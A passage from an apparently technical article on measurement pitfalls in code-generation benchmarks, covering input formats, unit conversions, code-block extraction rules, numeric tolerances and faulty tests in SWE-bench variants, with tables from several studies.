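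Many contest programmers read the whole input at once with `sys.stdin.read().split()`. Here that returns 10, 3, 4, 12, 30, 7 and 9, without showing where each station's readings end. This approach would work if each station's line started with its number of readings, so a small formatting choice by the evaluator can decide whether a common way of writing programs succeeds.

The grading harness can also make a correct program fail at the end of the input. If the last station has no readings and the harness removes trailing blank lines from the stored test, the program above tries to read a line that doesn't exist and stops with an error.

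In nested JSON, the stations could be grouped by region:

```
{"limit": 10,
 "regions": {
   "north": {"stations": {"A": [4, 12, 30], "B": []}},
   "south": {"stations": {"B": [7, 9]}}}}
```

The program now has to walk down through the keys:

```
import json, sys
data = json.load(sys.stdin)
stations = [s for region in data["regions"].values()
            for s in region["stations"].values()]
print(sum(all(r <= data["limit"] for r in s) for s in stations))
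```

`json.load` returns complete lists and numbers rather than text, so blank lines and text comparisons are no longer a problem. But programs can fail in new ways. A program that reads one line with `json.loads(input())` gets only the start of the data and stops with an error. One that leaves out the first `.values()` loops over the names "north" and "south" instead of the regions, and also stops. One that collects all the stations in a single dictionary by name runs without an error but gives the wrong answer. Both regions have a station B, so the second replaces the first, and the program prints 1.

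### Different problems in different formats

In *EffiBench-X*, Qing, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested 26 models on 623 contest problems in six programming languages. The benchmark mainly measures the speed and memory use of the generated programs, but it also reports pass@1 separately for function-style and standard-input problems. The table gives these scores for five of the models, in per cent.

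| Model | Functions | Standard input | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.50 | 63.92 | 28.58 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85.60 | 57.60 | 28.00 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.89 | 45.96 | 18.93 |
| GPT-4o mini | 38.12 | 33.63 | 4.49 |
| GPT-4o | 45.02 | 41.93 | 3.09 |

All 26 models did worse on standard input. Qing and colleagues conclude that models have more trouble with reading and writing data than with an algorithm's core logic.

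The comparison can't support this, because the two groups come from different places. Of the 623 problems, 338 are from LeetCode. The other 285 are from AtCoder (149), CodeChef (93), Aizu (33) and Codeforces (10). Gemini's overall score was 79.43%, which is what 338 function problems and 285 standard-input problems would give:

(338 × 92.50 + 285 × 63.92) / 623 = 79.43

No other whole-number split gives this result, so the function group is exactly as large as the LeetCode group, and the two almost certainly contain the same problems. If so, the gap between formats is also a gap between LeetCode and four other websites. Problems from different sites can differ in difficulty, clarity and how often their solutions appear in training data, and any of these differences could lower a score even if the input format had no effect.

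GPT-4o's small gap is a reason to doubt that parsing is the main cause. GPT-4o lost 3 points and Gemini lost almost 29, but if reading standard input were a major obstacle, the weaker model should struggle with it too. Perhaps the standard-input group contains many easy problems that both models solve and many hard ones that neither solves, while more of the LeetCode problems are too hard for GPT-4o but not for Gemini. This is only a guess, because the published scores don't separate easy problems from hard ones.

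The benchmark already contains most of what a fair comparison needs. Each function problem has a template that reads the test data from standard input as text, converts it, calls the model's function and prints the result. An evaluator could keep the problem and its 100 tests but remove the template, describe the text format in the prompt and have the model write the whole program.

### The same problems in both formats

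Ivanova and colleagues converted LiveCodeBench's LeetCode tasks to standard-input tasks when they built Multi-LCB, so that they could use one set of tests for every language. The AtCoder and Codeforces tasks already used standard input and stayed as they were.

To check the conversion, Ivanova and colleagues compared their own Python scores with published scores on the original LiveCodeBench. Scores were lower after the conversion in 16 of 17 comparisons, and the average drop across all 17 was 3.2 points. The researchers attribute this to normal variation between runs and conclude that the conversion did not make the Python tasks harder.

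Chance alone would rarely put 16 of 17 differences on the same side, so something systematic probably lowered the scores. It need not have been the format, because the old and new scores came from separate runs, possibly with different settings. A second set of runs by Ivanova and colleagues helps here. They repeated the test at a higher temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Eight of the 17 comparisons use the tasks from February to May 2025, for which both temperatures are available:

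| Model | Original format, published | Converted, temperature 0.2 | Converted, temperature 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 74.1 | 74.0 | 74.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 68.7 | 66.3 | 66.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.0 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 65.6 | 64.4 | 66.0 |
| OpenCodeReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 61.4 | 56.0 | 62.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 57.4 | 55.0 | 55.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 55.7 | 58.9 | 58.2 |
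| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 51.8 | 43.8 | 44.9 |
| Average | 62.6 | 60.3 | 61.6 |

At the higher temperature, the average drop shrinks from 2.3 points to 1.0, and nearly all of the remaining drop comes from Qwen3-235B-Instruct. Temperature, which is unrelated to the input format, thus accounts for more than half of the apparent effect.

The averages could still hide a real effect, because only the LeetCode tasks changed format. If they made up a third of the benchmark, a one-point drop overall would mean a three-point drop on the converted tasks. A better test would run both formats with the same settings and compare scores on the converted tasks alone. The AtCoder and Codeforces tasks could serve as a control, because the conversion couldn't explain a drop in their scores.

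The converted prompts are also flawed because they keep the original LeetCode examples alongside a sample in the new format. One prompt first gives the input as `enemyEnergies = [3, 2, 2], currentEnergy = 2`, and later as `3 2 2` on one line and `2` on the next. Only the second version matches the tests, so a program written to read variable names and brackets will fail.

Ivanova and colleagues also sorted the failures by type. Wrong answers were the most common type for every model, which they take as a sign that the main difficulty lies in the algorithms and not in parsing. But a program that misreads its input often prints a wrong answer too, as the river example shows, so these counts can't distinguish the two causes. Crashes were much more common in Java, C# and Go than in Python, which they see as support for the idea that reading standard input exposes weaknesses in handling data.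 They may be right, but changing the language also changes much else about the program.

### When the model has to guess the layout

A new arrangement can also lower a score if the prompt doesn't describe it well enough. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a description of the input files helps models on 15 tasks with transport and city data, such as cleaning a timetable or computing how often buses stop at a given place.

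In two of the conditions, the model had to answer in a single reply, and the harness ran the model's script once. One prompt contained only the task and the required outputs. The other also had an automatic summary of the input files, which for a table gave the number of rows and columns, the column names and types, and the first three rows. The input files were the same in both conditions.

The summary raised the pass rate from 43.7% to 55.5%, pooled over eight versions of the Qwen models with five attempts at each task. Since the data didn't change, this difference measures how much having to guess the layout lowers the pass rate, not whether one layout is harder than another. Over all sixteen local models in the study, the estimated gain was 10 points, with a 95% interval from 1 to 19.

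The effect varied widely between tasks. One task was to match each point of interest, such as a museum, to its nearest public-transport stop, which requires the right field names and coordinate order. With the summary, successful attempts rose from 12 of 40 to 34 of 40, and crashed scripts fell from 23 to 1. The 22 extra successes match the 22 avoided crashes, which suggests that many of the crashed scripts had a sound method but relied on a wrong guess about the files.

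Another task was to write a script that checks a data pipeline's output files and reports which checks passed. The summary lowered the pass rate by 25 percentage points (10 of 40 attempts), and crashes rose from 8 to 16. García-Carrasco and colleagues explain that the field information led models to attempt code they couldn't test. A detailed check of a named column has more chances to crash than a vague one. The crash counts fit this explanation but don't show what the failed scripts were meant to do. The longer prompt may also have hurt performance, since no condition tested for this by adding filler text of the same length.

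Nested data remained difficult even with the summary. One task was to turn a JSON file about points of interest into a clean table. Eleven Qwen configurations succeeded in none of 55 attempts without the summary and 6 of 55 with it. For JSON files, the summary contained only the top-level keys and a shortened sample, so it may have omitted some of the structure the program needed.

These were small models that run on a single consumer graphics card. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a much larger model, solved all 15 tasks without the summary and 14 with it, in one attempt each. Strong models may therefore gain little from a summary on tasks like these. (Letting the small models open the files and run code helped them more than the summary did, and a later section returns to this.)

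An evaluator who nests a benchmark's data should describe the new layout in full. Otherwise, a model may score lower only because it guessed the layout wrong.

### Depth and repeated names

*Right Values, Wrong Places* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines the errors models make when producing nested data. The model receives a flat list of records, for example addresses with their order and shipment numbers, and must write the nested JSON directly instead of writing code. The prompt contains every value and the rules for where each record belongs.

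The table shows how many of 24 outputs were entirely correct. Each had 48 records, and the numbers in brackets show how many branches each level had.

| Model | 2 levels (6 × 8) | 5 levels (2 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2) | 5 levels (2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 24 | 20 | 12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 24 | 23 | 12 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 15 | 0 | 0 |

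Every model did worse with five levels of nesting than with two. Depth can't be the whole explanation, because the two five-level shapes also gave different results. They branch differently, and the lowest level is always labelled "sender" and "recipient" in the easier shape but uses identifiers in the harder one.

The models usually kept the values but put them in the wrong place. On the easier five-level shape, Gemma 4 12B preserved 97% of the values but placed only 53% correctly. Records mostly moved as a whole, so an address could be complete but attached to the wrong order.

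Repeated identifiers caused some of these errors. In the original data, the same order number could appear under two different customers, like station B in the river example. Zhang and colleagues made the identifiers unique and tested three of the models again. On the easier five-level shape, Qwen3.5-9B had put 111 records in another record's place and now misplaced only 8 this way, while Ministral's count fell from 91 to 36. On the harder shape, all three models stopped making this error. But few outputs became entirely correct, because the models still left out records or wrote them outside the proper structure. On the easier shape, Qwen's correct outputs rose from 0 to 3 of 24, and Gemma's fell from 3 to 0.

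The order of the input mattered more for some models. Sorting the originally shuffled records into the order of the required output raised Qwen's result on the easier five-level shape from 0 to 24 of 24, and Gemma's from 3 to 8. When Zhang and colleagues also replaced the nested output with a flat list that gave each record's full path, all three models got every output right on both five-level shapes. This suggests that much of the difficulty was in keeping track of the structure while writing a long text, at least with reasoning switched off, as it was for Qwen and Gemma.

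These error rates don't predict how well models write code for nested data, because a correct loop treats every record the same way, however many there are. Repeated identifiers can still cause errors in code, so the tests should include some. Asking a model to rewrite test data as nested JSON may save evaluators time, but it risks the same errors. A small encoder program, as described earlier, is safer.

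### Same problem, same tests, new encoding

To measure the effect of an arrangement, an evaluator should keep the problem and its tests and change only the encoding. Going straight from function arguments to nested JSON on standard input breaks this rule, because the program must now read a stream and also walk through keys. Intermediate versions separate these costs:

| Version | Compare it with | Extra work it isolates |
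|---|---|---|
| Nested dictionary as an argument | List of lists as an argument | Walking through the keys |
| List of lists as JSON on standard input | List of lists as an argument | Reading a stream and printing the answer |
| Lines of numbers on standard input | List of lists as JSON on standard input | Splitting text and rebuilding lists |

All versions should contain the same facts, but the nested river example adds region and station names that the original function never receives. A drop in the score could then come from the added names rather than the nesting. To fix this, the original function could take a flat list of records, each with a region, a station name and its readings.

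The prompts should differ only in the worked examples and the paragraph that describes the input and output format. That paragraph should specify the order of the values, what an empty list looks like and whether names can repeat. The tests for every version should include empty lists and repeated names.

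## Converting units

A program with a unit error usually runs normally and returns a believable number, whereas mistakes with nested records often cause a crash. Studies of scientific code have repeatedly found unit errors in model-written code. But nobody seems to have measured how much pass@1 falls when the same coding task uses a different unit.

### What a model has to get right

Suppose the average-speed task gives distances in miles and still asks for km/h. For a single trip of 100 miles in 2 hours, the right answer is 80.4672:

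```
KM_PER_MILE = 1.609344

def average_speed(trips):
    miles = sum(t["distance_miles"] for t in trips)
    hours = sum(t["hours"] for t in trips)
    return miles * KM_PER_MILE / hours

average_speed([{"distance_miles": 100, "hours": 2}])    # 80.4672
```

To write this, a model has to notice the miles, know the factor, multiply by it instead of dividing, do so only once, and return the result in km/h. A slip at any step gives a different program:

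| Mistake | Number returned | Divided by the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooks the miles | 50 | 0.621 |
| Uses the nautical mile (1.852 km) | 92.6 | 1.151 |
| Divides by the factor | 31.07 | 0.386 |
| Converts each trip, then converts the total again | 129.5 | 1.609 |
| Converts correctly, then returns miles per hour | 50 | 0.621 |

All of these are ordinary road speeds, so the error isn't obvious from the output alone. If the ratio in the last column is 0.621 on every test, the program's algorithm works and only the conversion is wrong. Someone has to read the code to find out whether the program treats the miles as kilometres or gives its answer in the wrong unit.

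Some tasks can't reveal a missed conversion because the unit cancels out. For example, the longest trip's share of the total distance is the same in miles as in kilometres. *TrustDABench* excludes such tasks. It also requires an exact conversion factor, which rules out currencies, and an updated unit label wherever the data change.

### Which answers pass at which tolerance

A test harness that compares decimal numbers normally allows a small relative error. At a tolerance of 1e-3, it accepts any answer within 0.1% of the expected one, here from about 80.39 to 80.55. The table shows the results for programs that use different conversion factors.

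| Kilometres per mile | Answer | Relative error | 1e-6 | 1e-3 | 1e-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.609344 | 80.4672 | 0 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 1.60934 | 80.467 | 2.5e-6 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| 1.609 | 80.45 | 2.1e-4 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| 1.6 | 80 | 5.8e-3 | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| No conversion | 50 | 0.38 | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The output of 50 fails at all three tolerances. If the prompt states both units clearly, the failure is due to the model. The program that uses 1.609 performs every step of the conversion correctly and fails at 1e-6 only because the evaluator requires more digits than the prompt specifies.

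A strict tolerance can even separate two programs whose conversion factors both have six significant digits. At a tolerance of 1e-6, a program that converts miles to kilometres by multiplying by 1.60934 fails, while one that divides by 0.621371, the number of miles in a kilometre, passes because that factor happens to be closer to its exact value.

The remedy is to state the conversion factor and the tolerance in the prompt. If the prompt gives 1.609344 kilometres per mile and the program uses 1.6, a rejection at a relative tolerance of 1e-3 is due to the model's error. To test whether the model knows the factor, an evaluator has to leave it out, and should then choose a tolerance that accepts reasonable rounding but is smaller than the mistakes it is meant to catch. A British long ton is 1.6% heavier than a metric tonne, so a program that confuses them would pass at 2e-2.

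As with rounded inputs, no tolerance helps when the answer is a count. The 100-mile trip is faster than 80 km/h with the exact factor, but not with 1.6. The tests should avoid values this close to a limit unless the prompt gives the factor. (A later section deals with published benchmarks whose tests are too strict.)

### Temperatures and minutes

Converting Fahrenheit to Celsius requires subtracting 32 and then multiplying by 5/9. Readings of 68 °F and 86 °F are 20 °C and 30 °C, so their average is 25 °C. A program that doesn't convert the readings returns 77, one that omits the subtraction returns 42.8, and one that subtracts 32 after multiplying returns 10.8.

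The right formula also depends on whether the task asks for a temperature or a difference between temperatures. The two readings differ by 18 Fahrenheit degrees, which is converted to 10 Celsius degrees by multiplying by 5/9 without subtracting 32. A program that applies the whole formula to 18 returns −7.8, so a model that has memorised the formula can still get this task wrong.

Ratios are less useful for diagnosing temperature errors because they change from test to test. A program that omits the 32 always gives a result 17.8 degrees too high, so the evaluator should check differences too. A test whose only reading is −40 can't reveal a missing conversion, since −40 °F equals −40 °C, but it does catch both mistakes with the 32.

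Temperatures also expose a weakness of relative tolerances. The average of 30.2 °F and 33.8 °F is 0 °C. In Python, a program that averages the readings before converting returns 0, while one that converts each reading first returns about −1e-15 because of rounding. Both programs are correct, but a relative tolerance allows no error around zero, so the harness rejects one of them. Adding a small absolute tolerance, such as 1e-9, fixes this.

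Changing the time unit has no such complications. If a trip of 100 km takes 120 minutes, the speed is still 50 km/h, but a program that treats the minutes as hours returns 0.83. The main risk is converting in the wrong direction, because time is in the denominator. A program must either divide the minutes by 60 before calculating the speed or calculate kilometres per minute and then multiply by 60.

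The factor of 60 is exact, and any model that can program has learned it, so testing minutes alongside miles helps explain failures. If a model succeeds with minutes but fails with miles, the factor or the tolerance is a likely cause. If it fails with both, it is probably not accounting for the units or is mishandling the conversion itself.

### Unit errors in scientific code

Scientific programs mix units far more than benchmark exercises do, and several studies have examined the errors models make in them. In an early one, *Physics simulation capabilities of LLMs*, Ali-Dib and Menou (2023) gave GPT-4 about 50 advanced problems in fields such as planetary motion and the physics of stars. They judged that about 40% of the solutions might earn a passing grade, and they listed poor handling of physical units among the model's typical failures. They counted all physics mistakes in one category,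 so their results don't show how common unit errors were.

Rupprecht, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Text2Model*, did count them. Models had to turn descriptions of chemical reactors into programs in Modelica, a language for simulating physical systems. The researchers counted a unit conversion error when a model tried to convert a value to standard scientific units and got it wrong. They counted a unit conflict when an equation combined units that don't match, such as joules and calories. These are the counts for 26 reactor descriptions:

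| Model | Conversion errors | Unit conflicts | Errors of all kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 112 | 14 | 393 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with extra training | 41 | 0 | 155 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 63 | 189 |

Unit errors make up 60% of GPT-4o's errors. It often wrote conversion factors into its code, which is good practice, but didn't apply them consistently. Another model received extra training on the same 26 templates used in the test, with different numbers, which probably inflated its test results. On four new kinds of reactor problem, that model made 15 unit errors and GPT-4o made 6. All these figures are based on errors rather than failed programs, and one program can contain several errors.

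The trained model also declared its variables with Modelica's built-in types, such as `Concentration`, which let the simulation software check the units. GPT-4o and the original Llama mostly declared variables as plain numbers, whose units the software can't check.

del Campo, Cuervo and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?*, used a harder problem from GTOC 12, a spaceflight competition in which teams plan a fleet of ships to mine asteroids. They read through more than 600 debugging attempts by Gemini 2.5 Pro and named inconsistent units and coordinate systems as the most critical and pervasive source of error. The model mixed kilometres with metres and days with seconds, or combined the problem's units with the default units of a software library. This happened even though the researchers had put a warning about units across libraries in the agent's instructions.

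In one of their examples, the program used a Lambert solver, a routine that finds an orbit between two positions for a given travel time. The program passed distances in astronomical units (about 150 million km each), but the solver required kilometres and found no orbit. The model often took this to mean that it should search a wider range of launch dates, and kept changing the search instead of the units.

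*Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages* (Holbrook, Verduzco and Strachan, 2026) includes the newest models in these studies. Eight models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, wrote input scripts for LAMMPS, a program that simulates the motion of atoms. In the hardest of three tasks, a niobium projectile hits a target at 2 km/s. Under the unit setting the task needed, LAMMPS reads speeds in ångströms per picosecond (1 Å/ps is 100 m/s), so the correct value was 20. Scripts frequently gave 2000, the speed in metres per second, which made the projectile a hundred times too fast.

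Only one of the 80 scripts for this task was fully correct. Unit errors can't explain all the failures, since the most common faults were in the settings for the forces between atoms and in the geometry. Holbrook and colleagues don't say how many scripts contained the wrong speed.

They also gave two models a tool that checked a script's syntax and ran it for a few steps. Five of the six scripts written this way were correct. The sixth passed every automatic check but made the "converts twice" mistake from the miles example. It multiplied its dimensions by the crystal's spacing one extra time, which made the simulated system 3.3 times too large in each direction.

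Of the 766 imperfect simulations in *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (2026), 12.5% were wrong only in their coefficients or material values. A missed unit conversion would produce this kind of error, but so would a constant that the model recalled incorrectly.

All these studies find unit errors in tasks that had mixed or unfamiliar units to begin with. None compares results on the same task in two different units. Rupprecht and colleagues came closest by varying the units in their descriptions at random, but they didn't break down the errors by unit. The studies are good evidence that models make unit mistakes in code, but they don't show how many more tasks a model would fail if an evaluator converted a benchmark from kilometres to miles.

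### The same problem in two units

TrustDABench comes closest to a controlled test with code. Models write programs to analyse data files, and in some tasks a column is converted to another unit while the question and the right answer stay the same. But only 15 of the benchmark's 1,135 tasks with harmless changes do this, so one extra failure lowers a model's score on them by almost 7 percentage points. No larger comparison appears to exist for code generation or for mathematics problems that a model solves by writing a program.

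Better comparisons exist for problems that models answer directly in text. In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, Enevoldsen, Smart and colleagues (2026) made two English versions of 100 school maths problem templates, one with imperial units and one with metric. Across dozens of open models, the average scores were equivalent to within one percentage point. Templates without measurements can't show a difference, so the effect on those with measurements could be somewhat larger. Still, metric units in themselves seem no harder or easier than imperial ones.

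*Same Quantity, Different Answer* (Atta-Duncan, 2026) changed the units in the question but not the unit of the answer, so the model had to convert. For example, a problem gave lengths in centimetres instead of metres but still asked for the total in metres. On 1,000 pairs of problems, Mistral Small 4's score fell from 98.0% to 69.9% and GPT-OSS-20B's from 99.7% to 97.1%, while the scores of three versions of Qwen3.5 did not drop.

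Of Mistral's 301 wrong answers, 265 were off by a factor of exactly 10, 100 or 1,000. For example, when asked for the total length of 11 boards of 330 cm each, it answered 3630 metres instead of 36.3. It had multiplied correctly but put the wrong unit on the result.

The loss also depended on the type of problem. Mistral scored 98.0% when it had to add volumes and 44.3% when it had to multiply a length by a number of pieces. A test that used only one of these problem types would have understated or overstated the effect of units.

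Older papers report similar results. *NUMCoT* (2024) found that models had trouble remembering conversion ratios, and *Evaluating the Performance and Robustness of LLMs in Materials Science Q&A* (2024) found that mixing units in the questions lowered the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

These results may overstate the problem for code. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) had models compare quantities such as 110 cm and 1.2 m, and errors became more common as the two came closer in size. They conclude that the models rely more on rough cues from the numbers and units than on exact conversion. A program can't rely on such cues, and once the model has written the right factor in the right place, Python does the arithmetic correctly for every input. Mistral's typical answer to the converted problems was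 also only 11 tokens long, which left little room for working out a conversion, whereas code has to spell it out. But a model can write `return 11 * 330` as easily as "3630 meters", so it can also ignore the unit in code.

To measure the effect in code, an evaluator can write the average-speed task in four versions:

- kilometres in, km/h out;
- miles in, miles per hour out;
- miles in, km/h out, with the factor in the prompt;
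- miles in, km/h out, without the factor.

The score should hardly change between the first two versions, which need the same formula. A drop from the second to the third comes from having to convert units, and a further drop in the fourth comes from not knowing the conversion factor precisely enough. All four should use the same trips and tolerance, and the last two should also have the same expected outputs. Since Mistral's loss varied so much with the type of problem, the comparison needs many different tasks rather than one task rewritten a hundred times with new numbers.

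## Checking whether the grader caused the shift

*Adding Typos Made Haiku's Accuracy Go Up*, a blog post, describes an experiment in which typos in the prompts seemed to make a model better at programming. The experimenters tested Claude Haiku and Claude Opus, a small and a large model from Anthropic, on BigCodeBench. They added more and more typos, up to a rate of 16%, at which "quick brown fox" became "qucuk brown fox". Opus's accuracy fell by 9%, but Haiku's rose by 22%.

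Haiku's replies got shorter as typing errors increased, which counts against the experimenters' first suspicion that it worked harder on text that was harder to read. Two versions of Haiku scored higher with the errors, but small models from four other families did not. On two benchmarks of reasoning and science questions, the errors lowered Haiku's scores.

The saved replies showed that Haiku often split its answer into several code blocks, and the harness graded only the last one. At high error rates, Haiku switched from several blocks to a single one about 20% of the time, so the harness more often graded the actual solution. When the experimenters graded every block, the rise in its score disappeared. Changing only the harness raised Haiku's score from 31% to 53%, a slightly larger change than GPT-3.5's on HumanEval when the prompts switched from plain text to JSON.

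The false trend appeared because the typing errors changed how many blocks Haiku wrote. If that number had stayed the same, the faulty harness would have lowered Haiku's score by a similar amount at every error rate. A change of input format can also change the number of blocks. For example, a model given nested records may add a second block with sample data, and a harness that grades the last block then runs the sample data instead of the solution.

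### One reply under several extraction rules

Suppose a model has to write `count_above`, which counts the readings that exceed a limit. It writes a draft, notices a mistake, corrects it and adds an example. Its reply has three code blocks with explanations between them:

```
# Block 1
def count_above(limit, readings):
    return sum(r >= limit for r in readings)

# Block 2
def count_above(limit, readings):
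    """Return how many readings exceed limit."""
    return sum(r > limit for r in readings)

# Block 3
print(count_above(10, [4, 10, 30]))
```

One of the hidden tests has a reading equal to the limit. The result depends on which block the harness picks:

| Extraction rule | Code that runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First block | Block 1 | Fail: counts the reading equal to the limit |
| Last block | Block 3 | Fail: the function doesn't exist |
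| Longest valid block | Block 2 | Pass |
| Each block separately | All three in turn | Pass, because one of them passes |
| All blocks joined | All three together | Pass, because the second definition replaces the first |

Researchers use each of the first three rules. *GPT-4.1 Sets the Standard in Automated Experiment Design Using Novel Python Libraries* (2025) takes the first block, *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026) takes the last non-empty block, and *NovelAPIBench* (2026) takes the longest block that Python can parse.

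None of these rules is always right. If the example in block 3 were longer than the function, the longest-block rule would fail too. Joining the blocks works here because the harness calls the function, but in a standard-input task the extra `print` would spoil the output. Grading each block separately is a good way to find extraction faults, but it can inflate pass@1 because a reply with two rival solutions passes if either one is right.

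In *CodeTransBenchmark*, Kowalczuk, Weißl and colleagues (2026) measured how much the extraction rule affects scores. They had eight open models translate programs between programming languages, then applied four extraction rules to the same replies. The table gives the percentage of correct translations for four of the models.

| Extraction rule | Codestral | Dolphin-Mixtral | Mixtral | Llama 3 |
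|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove only the marks around code blocks | 23.7 | 24.4 | 15.6 | 11.3 |
| Also remove lines with typical opening phrases | 53.3 | 26.0 | 21.5 | 17.4 |
| Assume the reply starts with code | 53.6 | 25.3 | 5.4 | 0.0 |
| Judge each line as code or prose | 56.3 | 27.5 | 23.1 | 17.9 |

Dolphin-Mixtral comes out slightly ahead of Codestral under the first rule, but Codestral leads by almost 29 points under the last. Llama 3 scores zero under the third rule because it tended to begin with a remark about the code. These are small, older models that often ignored instructions on how to format their replies, so current models' scores should vary less.

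When extraction rules give different scores, the highest is usually the most accurate, since a rule is unlikely to turn a wrong program into one that passes the tests. This no longer holds if the harness repairs the code. The harness in *EpiCaR* (2026), for instance, adds the function's first line when a model leaves it out. If the prompt asked for a complete function, leaving out that line is a real mistake, and the repair hides it.

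Extraction may also explain an odd result in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scored 59.8% on a version of HumanEval with stricter tests when the prompt had no extra instructions, but about 88% when it had to return its code in JSON or XML. The paper attributes the gain to the model's hidden reasoning, which might benefit from the template a fixed output format provides. But the harness also used different extraction methods for plain, JSON and XML replies, and the score rose to at least 77% with any added instruction, even one that only described the task as urgent. The extractor may have handled the format of o3-mini's plain replies badly. The harness recorded which method extracted each program, but the paper doesn't report how many extractions failed, so checking this would require regrading the replies.

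### How much prompt sensitivity comes from scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue more broadly that rigid scoring causes much of the sensitivity to prompts that researchers have reported. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 differently worded prompt templates. They scored most of the benchmarks twice, once with fixed rules and once with another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one.

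They then measured how similar the model rankings were across templates, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The first three rows compare the same four open models under both kinds of scoring, and the last row covers all seven models.

| Benchmark | Fixed rules | Judged by a model |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.30 | 0.92 |
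| OpenbookQA (school science) | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Individual scores also varied less across the templates when the judge graded the answers. Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% under the fixed rules, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The standard deviation fell to half a point under the judge.

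On the multiple-choice benchmarks, which include the first three in the table, the two grading methods score different things. The fixed rules use the probabilities that the model assigned to the answer options, while the judge grades a reply the model wrote. The results therefore show that those probabilities are a poor guide to what a model would answer, but they don't show that a strict grader had rejected correct replies.

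MATH is a better comparison because both methods graded written answers. Its fixed rules simplify each expression and check whether it is mathematically equal to the correct one, so 1/2 and 0.5 both count. Switching to a judge made almost no difference with a rule-based grader this good.

Individual answers changed even with reliable grading. For each benchmark, human annotators checked one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. Across the six benchmarks, only 73% of the questions had the same result under every template, and on MATH only 68% did. The average scores were stable because gains and losses largely cancelled out, as they did on LiveCodeBench after the change to vaguer words.

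Hua and colleagues did not test models on code. Grading a program by running tests is more like the grading of MATH than like the other fixed rules, because the tests accept any program that produces the right output. Their argument is therefore a reason to check the harness, but their numbers don't apply to pass@1.

An evaluator also shouldn't replace the tests with a model judge. Fetanat compared the two on HumanEval and MBPP and found that a 72-billion-parameter judge approved 60.56% of the invalid Python answers from one model. With 128 attempts per problem, the judge accepted at least one of that model's answers on 96.44% of problems, while at least one passed the tests on 28.27%. The missing function names in MBPP make the 28.27% figure too low, but none of the 70,239 invalid answers in the study passed the tests.

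### What can still go wrong when the code runs

Running the code removes the problem of matching answers, but the grader can still fail a correct program. If the prompt imports Python's `math` module above the function and the reply repeats only the function, the program stops with an error unless the harness puts the import back. A program that reads standard input and prints `2.0` fails if the harness compares text and expects `2`. A numerical tolerance can be too strict, as in the miles example.

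Rabbi, Saha and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Translation Accuracy*, looked for such faults in code translation. They read 150 of about 600 failed translations by GPT-4o. Some C programs failed to compile only because the harness left out the option that links the math library. Some Python programs ran out of time under limits meant for faster languages. When a model converted Python tests to Java, it introduced errors in 5% to 10% of the 164 cases. Rabbi and colleagues don't report how many of the 150 failures were false, so the study shows which faults to look for but not how often they cause false failures.

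Their check for false failures is useful for any harness. They changed only the evaluation setup and reran the same program. If it passed, the setup had caused the failure. This check can't show whether a failure is false when the stored tests themselves require the wrong result.

### Tests that reject correct programs

The best evidence on faulty tests comes from SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks that give a model a real bug report or feature request from an open-source project. The model changes the project's code, and hidden tests grade the change. Those tests usually come from the original developers' fix, so they may check details specific to that fix.

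OpenAI released a version called SWE-bench Verified in 2024, after engineers had screened its 500 tasks for such problems. OpenAI retired that version in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). At least six engineers had reviewed each of 138 tasks that the model o3 didn't solve consistently, and they found serious faults in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. For one task, many valid solutions failed because the tests imported a function, `get_annotation`, that the task description never mentioned. In another 18.8% of the 138, the tests checked for features missing from the description.

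The 59.4% applies only to the group of tasks that a strong model had trouble with, where faulty tests are most likely. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark, and the 362 tasks outside that group may contain faults too. The second reason for retiring the benchmark was contamination, since all the leading models OpenAI tested could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead and withdrew that recommendation five months later. In July 2026, OpenAI audited Pro's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 of them, which then went through two separate reviews. One review, in which investigator agents examined the tasks and a researcher made the final judgment, found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). The other, in which a panel of five engineers reviewed each task, found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the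 public tasks were broken. The true figure could be higher, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

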